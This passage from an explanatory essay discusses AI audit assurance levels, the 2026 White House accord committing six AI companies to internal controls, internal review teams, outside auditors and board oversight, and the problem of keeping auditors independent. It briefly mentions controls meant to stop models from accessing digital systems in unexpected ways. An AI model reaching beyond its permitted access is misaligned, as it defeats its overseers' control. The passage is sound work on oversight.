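Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for AI companies, but similar labels would help readers of other software audits. A report based on files that Drizzle selected would rank near the bottom, no matter how good the model that read them was. A report could reach the top level only if the auditor had ruled out deception such as a hidden second server.

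Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could help with access by analysing information that is too sensitive to share directly, which is close to what Rowstron built. They also want an audit's findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the software.

### The White House commitments

Six AI companies promised to hire outside auditors when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that hears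 from both the team and the auditor.

In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to have minimum standards for the controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold the first board reviews by then.

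These audits mainly cover the safety of AI models, but they could include conformance checks. One planned control is meant to keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, and an auditor could state that as a claim and test it.

The commitments are voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and none of the dated commitments covers how much they will see or whether the public will learn what they find. Each company will hire its own auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system, and may do so a month before the minimum standards are in place.

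Government audits would free the auditor from the company's money but could expose it to political pressure. The United States has a government centre for AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. In Gujarat, the research team assigned the auditors and paid them from money raised for the study. A permanent system would need another body with no stake in the verdicts to assign and pay the auditors.
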